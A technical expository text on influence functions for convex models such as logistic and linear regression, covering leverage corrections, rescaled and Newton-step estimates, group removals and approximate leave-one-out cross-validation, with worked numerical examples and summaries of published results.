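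Such mistakes largely average out. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies penalties of this kind combined with an L2 term, when n and d are of similar size. It proves that assuming the zeros stay in place changes the average leave-one-out loss by at most about (log n)^1.5/√n. That is nearly as small as the error of the exact leave-one-out average as an estimate of performance on new data. The proof shows that removing an example switches at most roughly √n parameters, or groups of parameters, between zero and nonzero, up to logarithmic factors.

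A guarantee about the average is enough for choosing a penalty strength, but it is weaker for attribution, because the estimate for one example can be badly wrong even when the average is accurate. If a lasso coefficient is close to switching between zero and nonzero and the example of interest affects it, retraining would be safer.

### Stopping before the minimum

When the original model's training stops early, the retrained model also receives the training that the original missed. This extra training, which Bae and colleagues describe as a nuisance, shifts every comparison by about the same amount.

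In the intercept-only model with 200 positives in 1,000, suppose training stopped at log-odds of −1.400 instead of the minimum at −1.386. The average gradient per example is only about 0.002, so the model looks nearly converged. The influence estimate for removing a positive is −0.0051, but retraining to the minimum without it raises the log-odds by 0.0087. The signs differ because retraining also completes the unfinished training. Completing it with all 1,000 examples would have raised the log-odds by 0.0137, so the removal itself changes them by −0.0050, close to the estimate.

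The remedy for a convex model is to keep training until the summed gradient is much smaller than the gradient of one example. Ordinary stopping rules may not achieve this. With 55,000 examples, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the averaged gradient allows the summed gradient to reach 5.5 for each parameter, while a single example can contribute at most 1 if its features lie between 0 and 1. When training that far isn't practical, one can train the original model for the same number of extra steps on all the data and use that as the baseline.

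### Solving the linear system

Computing an influence estimate means solving a system of d linear equations. One can factor H once into triangular matrices, which makes every later solve fast. One can also use conjugate gradients, an iterative method that requires only products of H with vectors.

Factoring is the better choice whenever H fits comfortably in memory. In double precision, H takes about 8 MB for 1,000 parameters, 490 MB for the MNIST model's 7,840 and 80 GB for 100,000. Factoring gives an answer accurate to rounding error if H is well conditioned. It also makes the leverages that the Newton step needs practical to compute for all the training examples.

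Conjugate gradients are useful when d is too large to factor H or when there are only a few test quantities to examine. Building H takes about as much computation as d iterations, so if n is larger than d, conjugate gradients take less computation as long as the total number of iterations across all test quantities is below d. At 50 iterations per test quantity, the limit for the MNIST model would be about 150 test quantities, although factoring also uses modern hardware more efficiently, which operation counts don't capture. Sparse data, such as word counts, favour conjugate gradients further, because products with H can skip the zeros in the data, while H itself may have few zeros.

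The number of iterations depends on the condition number κ, which Fisher and colleagues define as the largest curvature any one example can have divided by the smallest curvature of the average loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they find that conjugate gradients need about n√κ products with the Hessian of a single example. Stochastic variance-reduced gradient, which samples examples but regularly corrects the sampling noise with a full pass over the data, needs about n + κ. With n = 55,000 and κ = 10,000, conjugate gradients need about 5.5 million products and stochastic variance-reduced gradient about 65,000. They also show that LiSSA, the method behind Koh and Liang's stochastic solver, is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic, and that its computation grows in proportion to the accuracy required.

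Stopping LiSSA too soon introduces bias as well as noise. Bae and colleagues note that stopping early acts like extra damping. LiSSA builds H⁻¹ by adding terms of the series I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, with H scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. After 5,000 steps, the estimate in a direction with curvature 0.001 has reached 99% of its correct value on average, but in a direction with curvature 0.0001 it has reached only 39%. The directions with the lowest curvature converge last, and they are also where removing an example can move the parameters furthest.

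A solver's usual stopping test can miss a large error in a nearly flat direction. The test multiplies the proposed solution by H and checks how far the result is from the right-hand side, and an error in such a direction barely changes that product. The relative error of the solution can be as large as the relative mismatch multiplied by the condition number of H. With a condition number of 10,000, a mismatch of 0.1% therefore allows an error up to ten times the size of the exact solution. Solving a few of the systems again with a much stricter tolerance would show whether the estimates still change.

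## Correcting the estimate when features are many and regularisation is weak

Even when the loss is convex and has no competing minima, a single example can supply much of the curvature. In linear regression, the influence estimate therefore falls short of the true effect of removing an example by a fraction equal to that example's leverage. With d features, n examples and no penalty, leverage averages d/n. Logistic regression has the same problem when d approaches n and the penalty is weak.

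### Effective dimension

The effective dimension of a fitted model is the sum of its leverages. Hastie's formula for ridge regression also gives it for logistic regression with an L2 penalty:

Σhᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼ/(cⱼ + λ)

Here cⱼ is the curvature that the examples supply in each of d perpendicular directions, including the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) at the trained parameters. (Fisher and colleagues' d⋆ is a different quantity, which describes the population and not one fitted model.)

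The average leverage is the effective dimension divided by n. The effective dimension is never larger than d, so the average leverage is at most d/n or 1, whichever is smaller. The table gives d/n for the six classification tasks that Rubinstein and Hopkins used in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. Its last column shows how much of the one-example Newton step the influence estimate would capture for an example with leverage d/n.

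| Dataset | Task | d | n | d/n | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.013 | 99% |
| Cat vs Dog | small photographs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | 79% |
| Truck vs Automobile | small photographs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | 79% |
| ESC-50 | natural or artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Enron | spam or ordinary email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 | 20% |
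| DogFish | photographs of dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 | close to 0 |

A penalty lowers the leverages, so the actual shares are higher than these, and for Enron and DogFish they depend heavily on λ.

### Separable classes

With many features, an unpenalised logistic regression may have no minimum. Data are called separable if some choice of parameters puts every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary. Scaling up those parameters makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without limit. A finite fit exists only if every linear boundary puts at least one example on the wrong side.

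Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when to expect this for Gaussian features, with n and d both large. Below a certain value of d/n a finite fit almost certainly exists, and above it one almost certainly doesn't. That threshold is

min over t₀ and t₁ of E[max(t₀Y + t₁YX − Z, 0)²]

Here X and Z are independent standard Gaussian variables, and Y is a label of 1 or −1 with log-odds β₀ + γX. The intercept β₀ controls the class balance, and γ is the signal strength. With balanced classes and no signal, the minimum is at t₀ = t₁ = 0, which leaves E[max(−Z, 0)²] = 1/2. So even if the labels are coin flips, an unpenalised fit needs about two examples per feature.

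The threshold falls towards zero as the signal gets stronger or the classes become less balanced. With 90% of labels in one class and no signal, it is 0.255. Candès and Sur checked this by simulating 50 datasets of 4,000 examples for each setting. A finite fit existed in all of them when d/n was below 0.24 and in none when it was above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of a binary outcome and to a broader family of feature distributions.

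The easier the classes are to tell apart, the more examples per feature an unpenalised fit needs. DogFish has more features than examples, so it is separable whatever the labels are, as long as no input is a weighted sum of the others. Enron's ratio of features to examples is 0.80, also well above the Gaussian threshold of 1/2, but its features are word counts, so the threshold only suggests that it is separable. A linear program can check whether a particular dataset is separable by searching for a separating boundary.

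An L2 penalty on all the parameters restores a finite minimum, but a weak one can leave the leverages high. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two training examples, both with x = 1 and a positive label. Without a penalty, θ goes to infinity. With λ = 0.01, it settles at 3.914, and each example has a leverage of 0.40. Removing one example lowers θ by 0.555. The influence estimate of this decrease is 0.405, which is 27% too small, and the Newton step gives 0.671, which is 21% too large. The Newton step overshoots because the remaining example's curvature rises as θ falls. So the Newton step can also be quite inaccurate when the data are separable and very few examples constrain the parameters.

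### The rescaled influence estimate

Rubinstein and Hopkins propose correcting each example for its own leverage and then adding up the results. For a set T of removed examples, the rescaled influence estimate of the parameter shift is

Σ H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), summed over the examples i in T

The rescaled estimate equals the Newton step when one example is removed, but generally not when several are, because the Newton step for a set uses the curvature left after removing the whole set. Computing that step requires solving a new linear system for each set, while the rescaled estimate needs only one factorisation of H for all sets. The rescaled estimate is also additive, so finding the k examples with the largest predicted combined effect on a linear score only requires sorting.

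The accuracy theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step for the same set. It has these conditions:

- Every example's loss is convex.
- No example has a very large gradient relative to the total curvature, and no leverage is close to 1.
- Different examples have nearly perpendicular gradients and curvature directions, once the inverse Hessian has been taken into account.
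- The quantity of interest isn't too sensitive to a shift in any one example's direction.

The gap then grows at most in proportion to k², for k up to a limit that depends on the same conditions. This result does not require n to be larger than d. However, a set of near-duplicates violates the third condition, because each adds curvature in the others' direction.

Rubinstein and Hopkins work through the example of least squares with Gaussian features, where n exceeds d by a constant factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step if k is well below n/√d. With the dimensions of Cat vs Dog, n/√d is about 212 examples, or 2.2% of the training set. They calculate that an earlier guarantee for the plain influence estimate applies only up to about n/d², or 0.002 of an example here. The theorem bounds only the distance to the Newton step, so any error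 between the Newton step and the retrained model is additional.

### Comparing the estimates with refitting

The main experiment in *Rescaled Influence Functions* used every dataset in the table except IMDB. For each dataset, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained a logistic regression with a mild L2 penalty, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, and refitted the model. They used a very strict stopping rule, so unfinished training should have contributed little to the differences.

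Some of the removed sets of examples were random. Others were clusters of the examples closest to a randomly chosen one, either in overall distance or in the value of a single feature. Each remaining set, of size k, was a random half of the 2k examples ranked highest by plain influence on the test loss or test predictions. Each method produced 40 sets per dataset, with sizes spread evenly over the range.

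For every set, they used three quantities to compare the plain, rescaled and Newton estimates with the results of refitting. Two were the total predicted probability of one class and the total loss, both over a mix of high-loss and randomly chosen test examples. The third, which they call self-loss, was the loss on the original training set, including the removed examples.

In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates fell close to the refitted values and agreed with the Newton step, while the plain estimates were too small. ESC-50 was a partial exception, with visible errors in the rescaled estimates. The evidence is a set of scatter plots, which show a consistent pattern but no typical percentage error.

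On Cat vs Dog, the plain estimates also put the sets in the wrong order. The relationship between estimated and actual effects depended on how a set was chosen, so a set with a larger estimate could have a smaller actual effect. The rescaled estimates remained accurate there. Leverage helps explain why influence estimates are often too small yet highly correlated with the actual effects, a question Koh and colleagues left open in 2019. If most examples have similar leverages, the plain estimates are all too small by about the same factor and the order is preserved, but the order may change when leverages vary.

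The experiment also helps to separate the errors from an influence estimate's two approximations, one of the parameter shift and one of that shift's effect on the loss or probability. In the main comparison, Rubinstein and Hopkins avoided the second approximation by putting the predicted parameters into the actual loss or probability. The results looked much the same when they used the chain rule's linear approximation instead, so most of the error came from the estimated parameter shift, at least for totals over many test examples. A single test example that the model already predicts well could behave differently.

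Choosing the most influential sets by *plain* influence tends to miss sets with high leverage but a small plain estimate, a weakness shared with Koh and Liang's test. The random and clustered sets only partly make up for this.

### Varying the number of examples and the penalty

Two further experiments each varied one factor and used self-loss as the measure. In the first, Rubinstein and Hopkins drew random subsets of IMDB, which kept d at 512 while reducing n. With many examples per feature, the plain and rescaled estimates were almost the same. As n fell, the plain estimates became much too small and the rescaled ones stayed more accurate, though the paper lists some IMDB subsets among the cases where the rescaled estimates were still imperfect.

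The second experiment varied λ on DogFish. The plain estimates were accurate only with a strong penalty, while the rescaled ones were accurate throughout. This is to be expected, since a strong penalty keeps the leverages low.

Better influence estimates aren't a good reason to increase λ. A stronger penalty gives a different model, and an accurate estimate for that model may be a poor guide to the one in use. If the stronger penalty also lowers the validation loss, that is a reason to use it, and the estimates improve as well.

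### A mislabelled image

In another test, Rubinstein and Hopkins took an image from the Truck vs Automobile test set, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training data. They then estimated how removing it would change the model's score for that image. Over many images, the plain estimates tended to understate the change, while the rescaled ones were much closer to the change found by refitting.

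For an example's own log-odds, the influence estimate simplifies to

hᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) / (pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Suppose the model has partly learned an image's wrong label and gives it a probability of 70%, and the image has a leverage of 0.6. The influence estimate for removing the image is −0.86, which would lower the probability of the wrong label to 50%. Someone reading that estimate would conclude that the model might still get the image wrong. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 0.6 gives −2.14, which lowers the probability to 21%.

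One of the main uses of influence estimates is to find mislabelled examples, and an unusual image with a wrong label can easily have high leverage. In that case, the plain estimate is least reliable for the rows that matter most. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe such mislabelling as a simple form of data poisoning (deliberate corruption of the training data), but they don't expect the rescaled estimate to be a secure defence against poisoning in general.

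### Approximate leave-one-out cross-validation

Statisticians had already developed the one-example correction for another purpose, estimating how well a model will predict new data. Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 80% of the examples, and with many features that can make the model noticeably worse. *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out* (Rahnama Rad and Maleki, 2018) shows that, as a result, cross-validation with three, five or ten folds overestimates the error of a lasso with 1,000 features and 250 examples. Leaving out one example at a time avoids most of this bias but requires fitting the model once per example.

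Their approximation needs only one fit. It estimates the score that example i would get from a model trained without it as

xᵢᵀθ̂ + (ℓᵢ′/ℓᵢ″) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

where ℓᵢ′ and ℓᵢ″ are the first and second derivatives of the example's loss with respect to its score. This is the Newton step applied to the example's own prediction, and with squared loss it gives the left-out errors in PRESS exactly. Averaging the loss at these scores gives the approximate leave-one-out error. Under assumptions that include Gaussian features, Rahnama Rad and Maleki prove that its difference from the exact leave-one-out error goes to zero as n and d grow together, even if d is larger than n.

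They also show that, with an L2 penalty, one can compute the leverages from an n × n matrix instead of the d × d Hessian, which saves computation when d is much larger than n. With 100,000 features and 2,000 examples, the matrix shrinks from 80 GB to 32 MB.

*Approximate Cross-validation* proves that, under its conditions, the errors from Newton steps and from plain influence estimates are both at most of order 1/n². These bounds don't rule out a need for the leverage correction when there are many features, because their constants depend on the size of the examples' gradients and curvatures, which usually grows with d. For features with unit variance, and with the curvature of the average loss held fixed, the bound on the gap between the two versions is of order (d/n)². That is tiny for IMDB, but it doesn't shrink if d grows in proportion to n.

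Errors in the influence estimate also matter less for cross-validation than for attribution. In linear regression, removing an example with a leverage of 0.2 makes its own residual 1.25 times as large, while the plain influence estimate predicts 1.2 times. This estimate is only 4% too small for the new residual, which cross-validation uses, but 20% too small for the change in the residual, which attribution uses.

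*Approximate Cross-validation* shows that choosing λ by approximate rather than exact cross-validation changes the resulting parameters by at most order 1/n, which is negligible next to the sampling variation. This result covers unpenalised logistic regression only if the parameters stay within a bounded region, and separable data violate that condition.

### Newfluence

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, apply the same theory to the effect of one training example on one test loss. They prove that when n and d grow in proportion,

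influence estimate ≈ (1 − hᵢ) × actual effect

Up to logarithmic factors, the actual effect is at most of order 1/√n and the remaining error is of order 1/n. If the number of features rises at the same rate as n, the leverages don't shrink, so collecting more examples doesn't help. The proof assumes Gaussian features, a smooth loss and a strongly convex penalty.

Newfluence takes the one-example Newton step and evaluates the test loss at the new parameters, which also removes the chain-rule error. In the paper's proof, that error is only of order 1/n, so the leverage correction usually matters more when d is comparable to n.

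Zou and colleagues tested Newfluence on simulated logistic regressions with twice as many features as examples. They measured how well it ranked the training examples with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. At λ = 0.01, the effective dimension was 0.344d, so the average leverage was 0.69. Newfluence had a tau of about 1.00 and the plain estimate had 0.88, and neither improved noticeably when the number of examples rose from 500 to 1,000. At λ = 10, the average leverage was about 0.05 and both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

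Zou and colleagues conclude that influence functions are unreliable in high dimensions. That seems fair for the size of an effect, because at a leverage of 0.69 the plain estimate is less than a third of the Newton step. It seems too strong for ranking, because a tau of 0.88 means 94% of pairs were in the right order, which is good enough for choosing rows to inspect. However, simulated Gaussian inputs probably have fairly similar leverages, so the ranking could be worse on real data, as it was for Cat vs Dog.

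### Computing the leverages first

The ratio d/n limits the average leverage but doesn't determine how leverage is spread across examples. In an unpenalised fit with 1,000 examples and 100 features, the average leverage is 0.1. If every example has a leverage of 0.1, the plain estimates are all 10% smaller than the Newton steps and the ranking is unaffected. But 50 examples could have a leverage of 0.95 and the other 950 a leverage of about 0.055. For those 50, the plain estimate would be only a twentieth of the Newton step, and they could drop far down the ranking.

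The first step is to compute the leverage of every training example at the λ used in training. The most useful figures are the largest leverages and those of the examples being considered for removal. If the largest leverage is 0.05, the plain estimate is within 5% of the Newton step for any single removal. If the leverages are high but similar, the plain ranking is still usable, although the sizes need correcting. If they vary widely, the rescaled estimate is the better default, and it takes little extra computation once H has been factored.

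The correction becomes unreliable when an example's leverage is very close to 1. At a leverage of 0.99, the rescaled estimate is 100 times the plain one, but an error of 0.005 in the leverage could make that factor anything from 67 to 200. There are usually few such examples, so it makes sense to remove them one at a time and refit the model each time.

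## Estimating the removal of a group of examples

Someone auditing a dataset often wants to remove a whole group of examples, such as every row from one hospital or every label from one annotator. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. That sum can be far too small when the members are similar, even if the estimate for each one is accurate. Deleting one of two near-identical rows changes the model little because the other still constrains it, but deleting both removes that constraint.

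### Two copies of one point

Adding a second copy of (4, 8) to the earlier four-point regression shows the problem. The data are now x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and y = 1, 2, 3, 8, 8, and the unpenalised fit through the origin has a slope of 78/46 ≈ 1.696. Removing one copy lowers the slope by only 0.162, but then removing the other lowers it by a further 0.533, to exactly 1.

Each copy has a gradient of −4.870 and a leverage of 16/46 ≈ 0.348, and H is 46. The predictions for removing both are:

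| Method | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| Sum of influence estimates | −0.212 |
| Sum of rescaled influence estimates | −0.325 |
| Newton step for the pair | −0.696 |
| Actual change | −0.696 |

The rescaled estimate, which corrects each example for its own leverage, is exact for removing either copy alone. But each estimate assumes the other copy stays, so adding the two counts the small effect of the first removal twice. The Newton step for the pair subtracts the curvature of both copies and gives −9.739/(46 − 32) = −0.696, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

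For c identical copies with a leverage of h each, Koh and colleagues show that in logistic regression the predicted changes in a test example's score satisfy

Newton step = influence estimate / (1 − ch)

The same formula holds in linear regression. Hu and colleagues find that removing all c copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing just one. This ratio is always more than c and grows without limit as ch approaches 1. In the example it is 4.3.

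Checking the influence estimates for single examples doesn't reveal how far off the estimate for a group can be. Suppose a dataset contains ten copies of a row, each with a leverage of 0.09. The estimate for removing any one of them is only 9% too small, but the estimate for removing all ten is 90% too small.

### The group's share of the curvature

Most groups aren't made of exact copies, but the same reasoning applies. Let C be the curvature that the group contributes to H. The Newton step for the group is (H − C)⁻¹Σgᵢ, and a little algebra gives

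Newton step − influence estimate = H⁻¹C × Newton step

H⁻¹C, the group's share of the curvature, generalizes leverage from one example to a group. In the five-point regression it is 32/46, and the influence estimate falls short of the actual change by that fraction. With more parameters, the group's share can differ between directions, so besides being too short, the influence estimate can point in a different direction from the Newton step.

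In linear and logistic regression, the group's largest share in any direction is at most the sum of its leverages. If the leverages add up to 0.05, the influence estimate is within 5% of the Newton step, with lengths measured using H. The estimate can still be close to the Newton step when the sum is large. For example, if a hundred examples with leverages of 0.01 each contribute to a different direction, the sum is 1 but the largest share is only 0.01.

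For linear regression, Hu and colleagues write the exact shift as

H⁻¹Xᵀ(I − M)⁻¹r

where X and r hold the inputs and residuals of the k removed examples. M is a k × k matrix with their leverages on its diagonal. The other entries are the cross-leverages xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ, which are large when two examples constrain the model in similar ways. The influence estimate leaves M out, and the rescaled estimate keeps only its diagonal. In the five-point regression, all four entries of M are 0.348, so both methods leave out a lot.

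This formula also makes the Newton step practical for small groups. If H is already factored, removing 20 examples from a model with 2,000 features requires solving a system with 20 unknowns instead of 2,000. The same formula works for logistic regression if M includes the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

### How the estimates did on real data

In 2019, Koh and colleagues looked for groups that would make the influence estimate inaccurate. They trained L2-regularised logistic regressions on five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences that might state that a chemical causes a disease. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups (slightly fewer for the digits), each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group.

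They built the groups in seven ways. Five of these produced up to 100 groups each:

- examples with similar values of one feature
- clusters of similar inputs
- clusters of similar gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset

The other 1,200 groups came from the examples with the most positive or most negative influence on the loss of one of six test examples.

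The Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 for changes in a test prediction, in a test loss and in the loss on the removed examples. The estimates were usually too small, often by a lot, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower a test loss. This exception is consistent with the chain-rule error, which exaggerates any fall in a convex loss. Koh and colleagues avoided this error by putting the predicted parameters into the actual loss, which improved the estimates for test losses but not by much for the loss on the removed examples.

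The wide range of group sizes may explain part of the high correlation. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, which made many of the comparisons easy. Koh and colleagues partly allowed for this by including small groups with both high and low average influence. Even so, correlations could be lower among groups of similar size.

The study also tested groups that already existed in the data. The chemical and disease data came with 28 labelling rules, and for the groups of sentences labelled by each rule, the correlation was about 1. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written with the help of 380 crowdworkers, the correlation for removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. This is still high enough to choose which workers' examples to look at first.

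### When the ranking can fail

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues compared the influence estimate with the group's Newton step, which was close to the actual effect on most of the datasets they checked. They then looked for conditions that guarantee the influence estimate is too small, but only by a limited amount.

They found two such cases, the removal of copies of a single example and, for any group, the loss on the removed examples themselves. In both, apart from terms that shrink quickly as λ grows, the Newton step's prediction lies between the influence estimate and a fixed multiple of it. For copies, the multiple is 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature that the data supply in any direction. A strong penalty therefore keeps the two predictions close, and in their experiments the correlation did generally rise with λ. But the penalties in the main experiments were much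 too weak for these limits to explain correlations as high as 0.99. The explanation that Rubinstein and Hopkins later proposed, that leverages are similar across examples, would account for more of the pattern.

No such limit exists for a test prediction and a mixed group. Koh and colleagues showed this with 120 synthetic examples from two overlapping 60-dimensional Gaussian clouds and a very weak penalty. They picked the 120 pairs of examples for which the influence estimate and the Newton step differed most in direction. They then solved for a test input that made the two methods' predictions roughly uncorrelated across these pairs. For some pairs, the predictions had opposite signs.

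This case is contrived, with only two examples per feature and a test input designed to cause errors. It does show that the method doesn't guarantee estimates that are too small but in the right order, even though this pattern is common on real data.

### Error rates for random and worst-case groups

The error rates for removing one random example from a logistic regression are the k = 1 case of a theorem in the 2026 paper by Rubinstein and Hopkins. Under the same assumptions, including Gaussian features, the theorem gives the growth of the errors with k, the size of the group. It treats two distances separately, the one from the retrained parameters to the Newton step and the one from the Newton step to the influence estimate. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its last row comes from the theorem's proof.

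| Distance | Random group | Worst group of size k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained parameters | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + √k·d^1.5)/n² |
| Size of the shift | √(kd)/n | (k + √(kd))/n |

Removing a random group of k examples shifts the parameters by about √(kd)/n. A typical gradient has a length of about √d, but the gradients in a random group point in many directions and partly cancel, so their sum has a length of about √(kd). H is about n in every direction, so the shift is this length divided by n. If someone instead picks k examples that all push the parameters the same way, the sum grows in proportion to k.

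The theorem gives absolute errors, but a user of these estimates usually cares about the relative error. For a random group, we can read it off by dividing the second row by the third:

relative error of the influence estimate ≈ (k + d)/n

This rule is an interpretation of the theorem, not a result that Rubinstein and Hopkins state. It requires the Newton step's error to be no larger than the gap between the two estimates, which holds up to a constant because √(kd) is at most (k + d)/2. When k and d are about equal, the error and the gap have the same order and could partly cancel, so the rule then gives only an upper bound.

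The k/n part of the rule arises because removing k random examples takes away about k/n of the curvature in every direction, which the influence estimate ignores. The d/n part is the average leverage of an unpenalised fit, which is already there when k = 1. So if d is 500, going from one random removal to 50 barely changes the relative error, but going to 5,000 makes it about ten times as large.

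The same division gives the Newton step a relative error of about √(kd)/n. The Newton step therefore has a clear advantage over the influence estimate when k is much smaller or much larger than d, and little advantage when they are similar. For the worst groups, the theorem shows a clear advantage only when k is much smaller than d. Dividing the rows is also less reliable for these groups, because the group with the largest error may not have the largest shift. A group whose gradients nearly cancel could have a small shift and a large relative error.

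### How far the rates apply

The proof requires both k and d to be well below √n. With 10,000 examples, that means removing far fewer than 100 of them and fitting far fewer than 100 features, so (k + d)/n is well below 2%. So the theorem confirms the rule only where the influence estimate for a random group is probably accurate anyway.

Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups hold until k and d reach a fixed fraction of n. They expect the removal of chosen groups to be harder to estimate, because a group can shift the parameters in the direction of a single retained input, which greatly changes the curvature of the loss on that input. This would add a term of k²d^1.5/n³ to the Newton step's worst-case error.

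Their experiments test the conjecture for random groups. They used two datasets with 512 features per example: 65,536 synthetic examples with Gaussian features, and IMDB film reviews with features from BERT, a language model with fixed weights. In both, the number of features is greater than √n, so the theorem doesn't apply. They removed random groups of increasing size and measured the distance from each estimate to the retrained parameters. The Newton step was substantially more accurate than both the plain and the rescaled influence estimates, especially for the larger groups.

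The BERT features gave a similar result, which is encouraging because they are not independent Gaussians. But both experiments removed examples at random, whereas the groups people ask about usually have something in common. If the examples from one hospital are the only ones with a certain feature, they supply nearly all the curvature in that direction, and we cannot use (k + d)/n to predict the error.

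### The second rescaling

The rescaled influence estimate corrects for each example's own leverage but not for the k/n of the curvature that a random group takes with it. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply it by the inverse of the fraction of examples retained:

n/(n − k) × Σ H⁻¹gᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), summed over the removed examples

They call this the doubly rescaled influence function. They prove that, for random groups, its distance from the Newton step is at most of order kd/n², the same order as the Newton step's error. Without the second factor, the distance also has a term of order k^1.5·√d/n², which dominates when k is larger than d. In both experiments, the doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were substantially more accurate than the plain and rescaled estimates.

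The factor is 1.05 when 5% of the data are removed and 1.33 when 25% are. This may be why the rescaled estimate looked nearly as good as the Newton step in Rubinstein and Hopkins's 2025 experiments, which never removed more than 5%. The factor depends only on k, so it can't change the ranking of groups of equal size.

For groups that aren't random, the second rescaling can make the estimate worse. The estimate overshoots if the removed examples supply less than their share of the curvature. It also overshoots when the penalty is strong, because removing examples doesn't change the penalty's part of H. For the worst groups, the theorem gives the same order of error with and without the second rescaling. The second rescaling therefore makes most sense for large random removals with a weak penalty.

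### Searching for the most influential group

Sometimes the goal is to find the k examples whose removal would change a result the most, rather than to estimate the effect of removing a given group. Economists have used this kind of search to check whether a published finding depends on a few rows of data. Trying every group is infeasible, since 1,000 examples contain about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. The usual shortcut is to score each example by its influence estimate and take the k highest.

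Hu and colleagues show that this can fail even in linear regression, and that correcting each score for leverage doesn't solve the problem. One reason is what they call amplification, where a group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects. For example, a regression through the origin on the points (1, 9), (1, 9), (4, 5), (4, 5) and (4, −2) has a fitted slope of 1, and we want to find the two points whose removal lowers it the most.

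| Removed pair | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single effects | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| both copies of (1, 9) | −0.320 | −0.327 | −0.333 |
| one of each | −0.240 | −0.281 | −0.364 |
| both copies of (4, 5) | −0.160 | −0.235 | −0.444 |

Both scores rank the pairs in exactly the wrong order. The points at x = 1 have large residuals but supply little curvature, so the effect of removing them together is close to the sum of their separate effects. The two copies of (4, 5) together supply 64% of the curvature, and removing one has little effect while the other remains.

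Effects can also cancel. Suppose we fit a line with an intercept to the labels 1, 1, −1, −5 and 4 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The fitted line is flat at zero, and we want to lower its prediction at x = 0. Removing the last point lowers it by 2 and removing the first lowers it by 0.5, and no other single removal lowers it as much. But removing both lowers it by only 1.67, less than removing the last point alone. The first point starts above the line, but without the last point the line tilts so far that the first point is below it, so removing the first point then raises the prediction. The best point to remove with the last one is the point at x = 0. Removing these two lowers the prediction by 2.43, although removing the point at x = 0 alone would raise it by 0.25.

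Hu and colleagues prove that both kinds of failure occur in a broad family of regressions, but they choose the labels and the test input to produce these failures, as they did for their single-example result. Scores corrected for leverage are guaranteed to find the best group if every cross-leverage is zero, which is rare in real data.

A better method, though it takes more computation, is to choose one example at a time and recompute the scores after each removal. In the table's example, using exact single effects, this adaptive search first removes a copy of (1, 9) and then a copy of (4, 5). The slope falls by 0.364, more than the 0.333 from sorting but less than 0.444. Hu and colleagues found consistent gains from the adaptive search on real datasets, including in classification.

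Redundancy causes similar trouble when the aim is to choose examples to keep. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, training a small neural network on the 500 to 5,000 images with the best influence scores gave a higher test loss than training on random images. The best-scoring images were so concentrated in some classes that other classes were missing.

### What second-order estimates add

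An influence estimate follows a straight line from the trained parameters. A second-order estimate also includes how the line bends, which depends on how pairs of removed examples interact. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived one for groups. As they remove weight from the group, they add weight to the other examples so that the total stays the same. If v is the ordinary influence estimate for the group and there is no penalty, their estimate of the shift after removal becomes, in the notation used here,

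n/(n − k) × [v + k/(n − k) × (Rv − v)], where R = (n/k)H⁻¹C

R compares the average curvature of the removed examples with the average over the whole dataset. For a random group the two are about the same, so the correction nearly vanishes, leaving the influence estimate multiplied by n/(n − k), the same factor as in the second rescaling. If the group has more curvature than average in the direction of v, the correction makes the estimate larger.

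For the two copies of (4, 8), the second-order estimate is −0.527. This is closer to the actual −0.696 than the rescaled estimate of −0.325, but still a quarter too small. The second-order estimate puts the three pairs in the table above in the correct order, with values of −0.213, −0.360 and −0.373. For the copies of (1, 9), though, it is further from the actual value than the plain estimate is.

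Basu and colleagues report that, for logistic regression on handwritten digits with half the training data removed, the second-order estimate improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. The estimate needs only one extra solve with the original H for each group. However, it assumes that the loss has a small third derivative, meaning that the curvature of the retained examples hardly changes as the parameters move. The Newton step ignores the same change, so adding more terms of this kind would lead to the Newton step rather than the retrained model.

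An accurate estimate can also require many of those extra terms. Hu and colleagues show that in linear regression, if the other examples keep their original weights, each higher order adds one more term of the series I + M + M² + … for (I − M)⁻¹. For the two copies of (4, 8), the first-, second- and third-order estimates are −0.212, −0.359 and −0.461, and getting within 1% of the answer takes 13 terms. When a small group supplies most of the curvature in some direction, solving the k × k system directly is easier and more accurate.

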